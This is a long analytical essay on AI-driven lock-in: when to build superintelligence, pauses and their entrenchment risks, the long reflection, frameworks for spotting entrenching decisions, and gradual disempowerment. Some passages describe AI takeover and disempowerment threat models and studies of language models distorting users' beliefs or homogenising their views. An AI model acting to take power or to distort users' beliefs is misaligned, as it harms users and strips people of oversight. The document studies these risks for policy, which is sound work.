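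Critics object to the person-affecting view itself. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and what people alive today want. He thinks most people would not accept even a small risk of AI killing everyone in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people. A commenter on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

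Bostrom replies that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more complex morality, so its implications are worth working out. He adds that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they don't answer the point about consent. As Bostrom recognises, old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, healthy and comfortable people do, so no single launch date would be best for everyone.

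### What the long run loses

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for haste that counts everyone who might ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

But because the future could last for billions of years, safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. This has affected how people use his title, "Astronomical Waste". As the reference page *Astronomical waste* explains, he used the phrase for the cost of delay, but later writers usually use it for the loss if expansion fails or goes badly.

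Suppose a ten-year delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay does people alive today far more harm than good, because the lower risk saves only 80 million of the eight billion in expectation. But if humanity's future would otherwise last a billion years, the lower risk adds an expected ten million years, which far outweighs the ten lost to delay.

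The verdicts differ because individuals can't wait as long as civilisation can. For someone who might have lived for centuries, dying of cancer a year before the cure is almost as bad as dying in a catastrophe. Civilisation can outlast everyone now living, as it has outlasted all earlier generations. A year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today, but by only one in a billion to be worthwhile for a civilisation with a billion-year future.

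The long-run view still doesn't support waiting forever, because other disasters could happen in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats create a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safe superintelligence would end them. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait depends on what counts:

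| What counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| People alive today, with the actual death rate | 0.8% | 11 years | 6.2% |
| The long-run future | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |

So even someone who cares only about the long run should eventually accept some risk. They should also be very worried about delays that might never end. If a ten-year pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and a civilisation that never built AGI would lose nearly all its potential, the expected loss would be ten million years, which would cancel the benefit of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point.

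### How prevention can entrench

An authority able to stop every first mover would need power similar to a first mover's. It would have to inspect every large data centre, find secret projects and make nuclear-armed states obey. If it needed advanced AI to do this, and denied that AI to everyone else, its leaders would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, since a strong enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism. Exempting national security from a pause could also move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight.

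A centralised project to build superintelligence slowly has a similar problem. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks whoever controls such a project could gradually become something like a world government, because they would decide whom the AI obeys. Other countries would have power only if those in control chose to share it.

A permanent halt would be a lock-in even without a tyrant, because it would remove every future that depends on AGI, including the best ones. This could happen without anyone choosing it, since a government could always have a good reason to wait one more year. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water in a minute. Even if no individual procrastinates, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so may their successors. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless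 delay, but it might not if one country or international body controlled the decision.

Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and that a civilisation without AGI would achieve a tenth of what it could with AGI. The pause would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 6%. If a civilisation without AGI could achieve half of what it could with AGI, the limit would be about 11%.

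A halt might not be stable either. MacAskill compares civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff, who will tire and fall if he stops but will be safe if he reaches the top. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, *Reason* magazine's review of his 2022 book, reports that he considers stagnation one of the biggest sources of risk of extinction or permanent collapse. He is worried about technological progress stalling in general, so a halt to AGI would be less dangerous if other research continued.

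A freeze would also preserve today's distribution of power. If governments banned new AI data centres, the United States would keep its large advantage over China in computing power, and most other countries would still have almost none. The most powerful would have a reason to support the freeze and to keep it longer than safety required. Their fear of rapid change may make a freeze easier to achieve, but it also makes them poor judges of when to end it.

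The risk of entrenchment depends on the kind of pause, because the features that make a pause hard to evade generally also make it hard to end. If a leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, the pause needs no outside enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but officials may keep it for too long or use it to take control of the technology. An international prohibition could stop rivals from advancing during the delay, but if it worked, development could not continue anywhere.

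### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for delay is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. In *The Precipice*, Ord places this period after humanity has made itself safe and before it tries to achieve its full potential. MacAskill suggested in *What We Owe the Future* that many centuries of reflection could be worthwhile before locking in values or settling other stars. On the long-run view, even a thousand-year delay would be worthwhile if it made a good outcome slightly more likely.

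In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to keep the world reflecting, or to limit competition between nations, might end up fixing everyone's values, which is the outcome it is meant to prevent. He accepts that competition could eventually make values converge too, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in competition.

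Hanson also doubts that reflection would achieve much, because he doesn't think expert deliberation was a major cause of past changes in values. If he is right, centuries of debate might simply preserve the opinions of whoever organised it.

This objection depends partly on how much the central power would have to control. During a long reflection, people could argue, experiment and live under many different governments, so long as nobody took certain irreversible steps. Stopping anyone from launching probes to other stars, for example, wouldn't require a censor or a world parliament. Rival states could also inspect each other, without a single authority in charge. MacAskill wanted the reflection to include free speech and a wide variety of cultures, partly because he also worries about everyone's values becoming the same.

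This addresses the objection that reflection requires control over everyone's opinions, but the enforcement problem remains. A single successful launch could be impossible to recall, so the inspectors would have to succeed every time, perhaps for centuries. Even a small yearly chance of failure would add up. Giving the inspectors more power would reduce that risk but make them more dangerous.

Hanson's alternative also has problems. He is sceptical that one group could take over the world with AGI, and he notes that human organisations can last a very long time while their values change. Even a power that ruled Earth for ages, he adds, would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. But a billion years of bad rule would still be an enormous loss, and if one group could take over, unregulated competition would not stop it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether competition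 or the institutions that restrain it are more likely to produce a permanent winner, and neither MacAskill nor Hanson has a way to measure that.

### Short pauses that people can renew

MacAskill has since proposed something more modest in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. He accepts that a centuries-long pause is politically impossible and suggests starting with a month. "Viatopia" is his name for a society on track to reach a nearly best outcome, whatever that turns out to be.

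In his example, the country leading in AI stops developing its most advanced systems for one month as progress begins to accelerate. Its leaders then decide whether they need another month, and they can later extend the pause by several months at a time. At each decision, they would know more than anyone knows now and have better AI advisers. A country with a lead of several months could start such a pause without an agreement or an international police force.

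MacAskill would apply the same method to political institutions. Once someone has built aligned human-level AI, the leading country could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the new world. If they needed more time, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. The process might take a few months or thousands of years, depending on how much reflection people needed.

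One commenter on the proposal worries that people who favour rapid AI development will see a month-long pause as the start of an indefinite one. Advertising that the pause could be extended might therefore make it harder to win support even for the first month. The commenter doesn't recommend hiding this possibility, because supporters should be honest about what they want.

The fear is reasonable, since officials might renew the pause automatically. If each monthly renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the pause will last ten months on average and has only about a 0.2% chance of lasting more than five years. If each renewal has a 99% chance, that figure rises to about 55%. A deadline is therefore not enough, and the pause should end unless its supporters give a new reason to continue, such as a safety test the system has failed.

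Another commenter points out that a series of ever-longer temporary constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in, another case of lock-in escape velocity. The commenter adds that a government entrenching itself always has a motive to stay in power, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds about whether to continue. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection will convince them that they need more, but it might instead make them impatient or give them time to organise a takeover.

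Keeping each term short would help. If a constitution lasts one month, then two, then four, and keeps doubling, its tenth term will end after 85 years, and its supporters will have had to win only nine renewals. With monthly terms, they would have had to win 1,022 over the same period. The rules should therefore limit how far anyone can extend the next term, and the people who benefit from an extension shouldn't be the only ones who vote on it.

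Temporary agreements can also be easier to reach. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years. If AGI compresses decades of change into months, even 19 years could be far too long, so MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after computers have done a certain amount of work.

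### Entrenchment that people want

Jefferson's rule would apply to good laws as well as bad ones. A society would have to renew its ban on slavery every 19 years, giving slavery's supporters a new opportunity each time. For most of history, few people seriously questioned slavery, and the movement that ended it grew out of religious dissent in the 18th century. Nothing guarantees that such progress will last, so there is a good case for making it very hard to reverse.

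Many constitutions already entrench basic rights. Germany's constitution prohibits amendments that would affect the principle of human dignity. But the same method can protect an injustice. In 1861 the United States Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery by constitutional amendment four years later. If the Corwin Amendment had taken effect and been obeyed, it would have closed that route to abolition.

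People would lose very little if a permanent ban on slavery somehow turned out to be wrong, but permanently protecting slavery by mistake would leave millions of people with no lawful escape. Slavery also silences those with the strongest reason to object, while a ban lets everyone keep arguing. Entrenching a right is therefore easiest to justify when the right helps people find and correct other errors, as free speech and fair elections do.

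MacAskill calls the need for such protections the "lock-in paradox", since people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The paradox is less puzzling if lock-in is a matter of degree. A rule that nobody may cancel elections removes a few possible futures and keeps many more open. But some rights, such as a permanent right to own whatever star system you reach first, would protect their holders by excluding everyone else.

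### Which lock-ins should people try to prevent?

Preventing *all* lock-in would mean opposing permanent protection for basic rights, even when it keeps other options open. Preventing *bad* lock-in avoids this mistake, but people disagree about what is bad, and the powerful will usually approve of their own rule. A third possibility is to prevent *premature* lock-in, meaning that nobody should settle a question permanently while it is still seriously disputed and people could learn more about it. The three aims give different verdicts:

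| Outcome | Prevent all lock-in | Prevent bad lock-in | Prevent premature lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler seizes permanent power next year | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent |
| Governments permanently ban slavery | Prevent | Allow | Allow |
| Governments permanently ban AGI next year | Prevent | Depends on what AGI would do | Prevent |
| States permanently divide the galaxy next year | Prevent | Depends on the division | Prevent |
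| After centuries of free debate, people choose a cruel regime | Prevent | Prevent | Allow |

The third aim has a practical advantage. Two governments that disagree about the best way to divide the galaxy could still agree that next year is too soon to do it, without either admitting that its own plan is bad.

It is incomplete, though, as the last row shows. A terrible outcome doesn't become acceptable because people took a long time to choose it. Calling a settlement premature can also excuse delay indefinitely, since someone can always think of another question to study. And if a rival is about to impose something worse, an early and imperfect settlement may be the best one available.

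The goal should therefore be to prevent bad lock-in, which could include a permanent halt or a permanent enforcement agency. Settling a contested question early is a strong sign of bad lock-in when a wrong answer would be very harmful. The presumption against settling such questions early should weaken as people learn more, and any delay should get the same scrutiny as the decision it postpones.

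## How can an entrenching decision be recognised before it is taken?

Preventing bad lock-in depends on spotting the decisions that cause it while people can still change them. Few of these decisions will look like a seizure of power. A defence ministry might order drone-control software, or a legislature might pass a mining law, without anyone thinking the decision would settle the distant future. Nobody has a proven method for identifying such decisions, but several frameworks cover parts of the problem.

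### Measuring a lasting effect

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value of a lasting change into three factors. *Persistence* is how long the new state of affairs lasts. *Contingency* is the share of that time that depends on the decision. *Significance* is the average value per year that the state adds during the extra time. If *V* is the state's total value, *T* is its duration and Δ marks the difference the decision makes, then

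Δ*V* = (Δ*V*/Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T*/*T*),

where the factors on the right are significance, persistence and contingency.

A decision can create something that lasts a very long time and still make little difference, if much the same thing would soon have happened anyway. Suppose a government gives one company a monopoly on the Moon's ice, which lasts 1,000 years and leaves everyone else 2 points a year worse off. If nobody else would ever have granted it, contingency is 1 and the decision causes a total loss of 2,000 points. If another government would have granted the same monopoly ten years later, the decision accounts for only ten of those 1,000 years, so contingency is 0.01 and the loss is 20 points.

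The method is easy to misuse when the factors are uncertain. Multiplying the separate averages of the factors doesn't generally give the right answer, as MacAskill and his co-authors point out. For example, a new regime might have a 99% chance of lasting ten years and adding 1 point a year, and a 1% chance of lasting a million years and subtracting 5 points a year. On average it adds 0.94 points a year and lasts about 10,010 years, and multiplying these averages gives a gain of about 9,400 points. The true expected value is a loss of about 50,000 points, because the regime lasts far longer if it is harmful. AI could easily produce cases like this, since the rulers most determined to stay in power may also be the worst.

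The framework fits some decisions badly. If a national AGI project is coming anyway, and the only choice is whether courts may inspect it, the decision may not change how long the project lasts. Δ*T* is then zero, and the formula divides by it. MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative in which contingency is the share of the state's *value* that depends on the decision. They recommend both versions as aids to rough estimation and don't claim either is definitive.

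A lock-in narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes, so it also helps to estimate how far a decision would narrow that range. A simple measure is the effective number of outcomes, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of each outcome. If five groups have equal chances of controlling most resources, the effective number is 5. It falls to 4 if one group's chance rises to 40% and the others fall to 15% each, and to about 1.1 if one group has a 96% chance and the others have 1% each. This measures how much a decision would settle, but not whether the remaining outcomes are good, and the probabilities would be guesses.

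### Can the decision wait?

Some AI strategists argue that researchers should "punt" any question that can safely wait. They expect AI to do a great deal of strategy research before long, which would make much of today's work on the same questions nearly worthless. Their rough guess is that the world's capacity for this research will be 100 times greater in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. On this view, researchers can postpone the question of how to divide up galaxies, but they should work now on which checks on power will stop working once AI does much of a government's work, because people need that answer before AI can help much with the research. The strategists would still do a little work on the postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

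This advice is sensible for research but only partly applies to decisions. Nobody needs a theory of galactic property this year, but a parliament could pass a law next year that gives permanent title to whoever arrives first, so the research can wait only if the law does too. The strategists also admit that nobody knows in what order AI will gain its abilities, so a lot could happen before it is good at strategy. Whoever controls the best systems may also get the best advice first. A decision is safe to postpone only if the people who make it later will be better informed, still able to choose, and reasonably well motivated.

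### Four questions

These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any major decision on AI:

- What would reversing it require?
- Who would have both the power and the motive to reverse it?
- How fast would the opportunity to reverse it close?
- Would it make further entrenchment easier?

A decision is reversible only if people have a realistic way to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently having no realistic way to regain it, and notes that people could keep formal authority even then. For example, a parliament might still be able to vote to switch off the systems that run the power grid, but it has little real choice if doing so would black out the country.

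The last question is meant to identify lock-in escape velocity, which can begin with a decision that is easy to reverse. The answers to all four questions also depend on what would happen if the decision were not taken.

Here is how the questions apply to five possible decisions:

| Decision | What reversal requires | Who could and would reverse it | When the opportunity closes | Further entrenchment |
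|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model's weights | Deleting every copy | Nobody | Within hours or days | Usually harder |
| Give AI systems legal rights | Repealing a law | Depends on the rights | Unclear; sooner if AI systems can vote | Possibly much easier |
| Let the first to arrive own resources in space | A new law now, taking territory later | Legislators now, owners later | When large-scale settlement begins | Easier |
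| Put all AGI work in one national project | Breaking up the project | The government, if willing | When the project outgrows outside checks | Easier |
| Build military AI that obeys one person | That person's consent, or greater force | Probably nobody | When human forces can no longer resist | Much easier |

**Model weights.** A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't get them back once people have downloaded them. This is the least reversible of the five decisions, but it makes permanent only the access to one model, which better models will soon make obsolete. A release also usually spreads power instead of concentrating it. And the outcome may not depend much on one company's decision, since open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. The exception is a model that could help someone kill a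 large part of humanity, because that harm would outlast the model. Researchers might discover such an ability only after the release, so the company can't always know beforehand whether its model is that dangerous.

A legislature could, on paper, repeal AI rights a year after granting them, but whether it would do so depends on which rights it had granted. A ban on treating AI systems cruelly would leave people free to repeal it later, but rights to vote and own property might not, because AI systems can be copied and the copies could come to outvote or outspend anyone who favoured repeal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists restrictions on AI ownership of assets among the ways to stop AI gaining too much influence.

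Refusing rights to AI systems could also be hard to reverse. If some of these systems can suffer, companies that profit from owning them will have a strong motive to keep the law as it is, as slaveholders did. Nobody knows whether future systems will have interests that deserve protection, or whether they would vote as a bloc. Answering the four questions doesn't resolve either uncertainty, but it does show that protection from harm is much easier to take back than a share of power.

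A rule that gives space resources to whoever claims them first would be easy to abolish today, because hardly anyone would lose by it. After large-scale settlement, the only people able to abolish it would be those it had enriched. The rule might start to become entrenched much earlier, by attracting investors who then lobby to keep it. But we don't yet know whether owners could defend what they claimed. If they couldn't, the rule would matter far less than its supporters and critics expect.

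The government could break up a single national AGI project, or share its models, only while courts, legislators and outside companies had AI good enough to check what the project was doing. After that, the project's leaders would have the strongest systems, the best information and the least reason to agree to either step. Outsiders might not notice this change until it had happened. Competing projects wouldn't necessarily be safer, since they might make an AI takeover more likely. If a national project is likely anyway, who gets to inspect it is a more open question than whether to create it.

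Military AI that obeys one person gives the clearest warning of the five. Soldiers and police can refuse orders and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, they can also overthrow a government that antagonises them or stand aside while others do. Replacing them with an automated force removes both checks. It is less clear when the decision becomes irreversible. A president with one squadron of obedient drones couldn't defy a whole army, but nobody knows how much of the armed forces would have to be automated before a president could. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink so subtly that nobody would notice until people had already given up their authority.

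### How well can anyone judge persistence?

The answers above are forecasts of how long things will last. Constitutions offer one way to check such forecasts, since the people who write them usually hope they will endure. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied some 760 constitutions adopted since 1789 and found, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, that only half survive for more than 19 years. Ginsburg told the University of Illinois News Bureau that there was "a lot of infant mortality" among them.

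Lock-in would come from the rare institution that survives, and the median lifespan is little help in predicting which one that will be. Constitutions, for example, have a median life of 19 years. If they all had the same risk of failure each year, that risk would be about 3.6%, and a constitution would have about a one in 5,700 chance of reaching the present age of the American one. Countries have enacted only about 900, so the American constitution is either very lucky or much safer than average. Elkins and colleagues find that political and social crises endanger constitutions, but that some design features lower the risk substantially.

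An institution can also last because it is open to change. In a paper reported by the news site The Local, Ginsburg and James Melton concluded that Norway's constitution, one of only 14 to have reached the age of 100, had lasted for 200 years because it was easy to change. A test that only counted years would flag it as entrenching, even though Norwegians have been able to keep revising it. Future institutions may also be less fragile than past ones, since no past constitution had AGI to enforce it.

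The keyboard is a simpler case, and experts still disagree about it. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with QWERTY because so many people had learned it, even though August Dvorak's rival layout was better. He cited US Navy experiments which suggested that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy's tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They also described a 1956 government test in which switching to Dvorak's layout gave typists no advantage over further practice on QWERTY.

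Economists agree that QWERTY has persisted, but disagree about whether people would have been better off with another layout. They still disagreed after a century of use, even though they could measure typing speeds, so nobody should expect a confident answer about the long-run effects of AI property rights.

Economists have also looked for persistence on a much larger scale, by checking whether places with different histories still differ centuries later (for example, whether people are less trusting today in regions that suffered most from the slave trade). In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-analysed 27 of these studies from leading journals. He was concerned that neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so 100 neighbouring districts provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated ones.

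To test this, Kelly replaced the historical data with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the random numbers often fitted the modern outcome better than the real data did. This removes much of the support for confident claims that old events still shape the present, though it doesn't prove that the real effects have faded, because a weak test can miss a real effect. Even sound studies would be an unreliable guide to how often events have lasting effects, since researchers are more likely to study events whose effects seem to have survived.

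### Evidence from language models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied one way AI itself might entrench beliefs. Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. Qiu and colleagues suspected that this loop could make a whole population confident in the same false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes their own measurements and tells the AI what they currently believe, and the AI broadcasts a combined estimate. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence even though it already includes their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from their exaggerated confidence, and the error grows. Let *λ*₁ be how far the AI trusts each person and *λ*₂ how far each person trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's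 belief as much as their own. The group eventually finds the truth if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ ≤ 1,

and otherwise it is certain not to. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough for the group to fail.

Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger group, so the condition won't automatically hold for millions of users, even though it sounds easy to meet. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people.

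They next simulated 100 people with a small language model and had each one repeatedly consult an AI "authority" about a contested topic, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. The authority's only information about the simulated people's views came from what they had told it, and it had no other source on the topic. On all four topics tested, opinions started out varied and ended up clustered near one extreme. However, the simulated people never encountered new evidence about the topic, and real people may not defer so readily.

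The real-world test used 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The team measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, which is more suggestive because a slow change in who was using the service wouldn't easily explain such sudden turns.

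A further check on the most active 1% of users gave weaker evidence. All six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. A year of slightly less diverse conversations is also far from a permanent change in anyone's values. Still, the study shows that people can look for early signs of entrenchment in data.

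### Entrenchment without a decision

The four questions can only be applied to a decision, and there may not be one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts *decisive* risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040 after years of AI-driven disinformation, surveillance, hacking and unemployment, a cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. A healthier world might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, nobody trusts official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

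Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might never produce an obvious crisis. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI takes over this work, companies and states will have less reason to look after people. States that live on oil revenue already show a mild form of the problem, because a government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens can more easily ignore them.

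Nobody has to plan any of this. Each firm automates to keep up with its competitors, and each government to keep up with its rivals. Efforts to fix one problem can make another worse. If a state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, for example, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile the economy may be growing quickly, so most people might think things are going well.

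Testing each decision separately would miss entrenchment that results from several decisions together. Suppose a government has 20 ministries, and its officials can block an unlawful order as long as at least ten ministries still rely on human staff. That check survives the automation of the first ten ministries but not the eleventh. The eleventh decision looks exactly like the others, and in reality nobody would know that the limit was ten.

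In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks such scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. In their accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but historically people have organised, protested and changed how they used new technologies. He expects major conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they think is coming.

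A smooth, unopposed decline in human influence is implausible, but opposition works only while people have some leverage. Workers can win a strike if employers need them, and protesters can bring down a government if soldiers won't fire on them. Gradual disempowerment would weaken both kinds of leverage, so a backlash that might stop it early on might fail 20 years later. Conflict could also make things worse if it persuaded governments to automate their police.

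### What to monitor instead

One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, which is the hardest part. Kulveit and colleagues also leave that as a question for research, but they suggest things to measure:

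- in the economy, AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision
- in culture, how much of the most popular material comes from AI, and how common close relationships between people and AI are
- in politics, how complex legislation has become, how far AI is involved in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and whether voting still changes what governments do

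No single number would be enough to recognise an entrenching decision in advance. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about tracking change in the economy alone, where investment, adoption by firms, robots, electricity use and employment each measure a different part of that change.

Most of these figures show how much AI people use, which is only loosely related to whether they could stop. A hospital that uses AI for every diagnosis but could manage without it next week is in a better position than one that uses it for half and has dismissed the doctors who could make those diagnoses themselves. A more informative measure would be how long each important institution would need to get working again without its AI systems, and whether that time was growing. This applies the question about reversal to a trend instead of a decision.

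In *Who's in Charge?*, an example of large-scale monitoring, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or make personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem was a serious risk of distorting a user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

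Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users rated the worrying conversations more favourably than average, so companies can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem. The study is a limited measure of entrenchment because it covers individual chats, not institutions. It also mostly records the potential for harm, since researchers can't see what people did afterwards. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, and outsiders would need similar access to check the results.

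### False alarms

Even a good test would produce mostly false alarms if entrenching decisions are rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 important decisions about AI would entrench something harmful, a test that catches 80% of them would flag 80. If the test also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, it would add 990 false alarms. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged decisions, or about 7.5%, would entrench something harmful.

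The test is still informative. About 7.5% of flagged decisions would be entrenching, compared with 1% of all decisions and about 0.2% of unflagged ones. If a second review were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 39% of decisions flagged twice would be entrenching, but requiring two flags would let through 36 of the 100 harmful decisions instead of 20. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both reviews would rely on the same guesses about persistence.

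Choosing which decisions to test helps more. If 20% of decisions about who commands automated weapons would entrench someone's power, two thirds of the flags in that area would be correct. It therefore makes sense to test the few kinds of decision where the danger is concentrated, and not routine ones such as buying office software.

These accuracy figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones without waiting to see which decisions proved permanent. The test could perform much worse, especially against people trying to entrench themselves, who can split a plan into harmless-looking steps or write a reversal clause they never intend to honour. If such tactics halved the share of harmful decisions that the test caught, fewer than 4% of the decisions it flagged would be harmful.

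Precaution can be worthwhile even with a high rate of false alarms. Blocking every flagged decision would stop about 12 harmless ones for each harmful one, which is justified if a bad lock-in is more than 12 times as bad as blocking a useful policy. That is surely true of a permanent dictatorship, but it may not be true of a milder lock-in, or when the useful policy would save many lives. Blocking a decision can also entrench something, as a permanent ban on AGI would.

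Giving strict priority to preventing lock-in rules out this comparison. Suppose officials could adopt a looser test that catches 95% of harmful decisions but wrongly flags half of the rest. It would stop 15 more harmful decisions and 3,960 more harmless ones, or 264 harmless decisions for each additional harmful one. If blocking decisions carried no lock-in risk of its own, strict priority would require officials to choose the looser test, and then to prefer a test that flagged everything, because it would miss nothing. If blocking does carry such a risk, they would need to estimate whether each block prevented more lock-in than it caused, and the evidence on persistence gives little reason to trust such a precise estimate.

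## What would an AI strategy built on this priority do?

Since nobody can reliably predict which decisions will be entrenching, a strategy against entrenchment needs measures that help regardless of which ones turn out to matter. Governments can make new powers expire, divide control of AI among people able to check each other, limit claims in space, train their officials and slow AI development. They can also try to improve the outcome of any lock-in that still happens.

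### Temporary commitments

A reauthorisation clause ends a law or institution on a set date unless people vote to renew it. It guards against arrangements that outlast the reasons for them, such as an AGI project that keeps its emergency powers because nobody can get the votes to remove them.

Thomas Jefferson made the classic case for giving laws an expiry date in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He worked out from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire by then because one generation has no right to bind the next. If people enforce a law for longer, he wrote in a passage that Forethought quotes, "it is an act of force and not of right". He didn't think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute, since factions and private interests can block repeal.

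A simple example supports him. Suppose that two legislative chambers and a president must all agree to pass, renew or repeal a law, and that each is independently 70% likely to oppose a particular law. The chance that all three oppose it, and so repeal it, is only 34%. If the law instead expires unless renewed, it survives only if all three support it, so the chance that it ends is 97%.

The same clause can endanger good laws. If each of the three is 70% likely to *support* a law, it has less than a 3% chance of being repealed but a 66% chance of lapsing at renewal. Madison replied to Jefferson that expiring laws would make property insecure and could leave periods with no government. Reauthorisation clauses are therefore better suited to grants of power than to basic rights. They also suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives the rights of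 AI systems, the use of space resources and the governance of an AGI project as examples.

Jefferson's calculation would give far too long a term if ageing were cured. With the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's model, half of today's adults would still be alive after 970 years. It makes more sense to set the term by how fast circumstances are changing.

The satellite organisation Intelsat shows that a dominant country can accept a temporary arrangement and later give up control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed in August 1964. The United States got 60.1% of the votes, and COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up, managed the system. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other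 members with 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. Talks on permanent terms began in February 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Intelsat later lost business to those systems and to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

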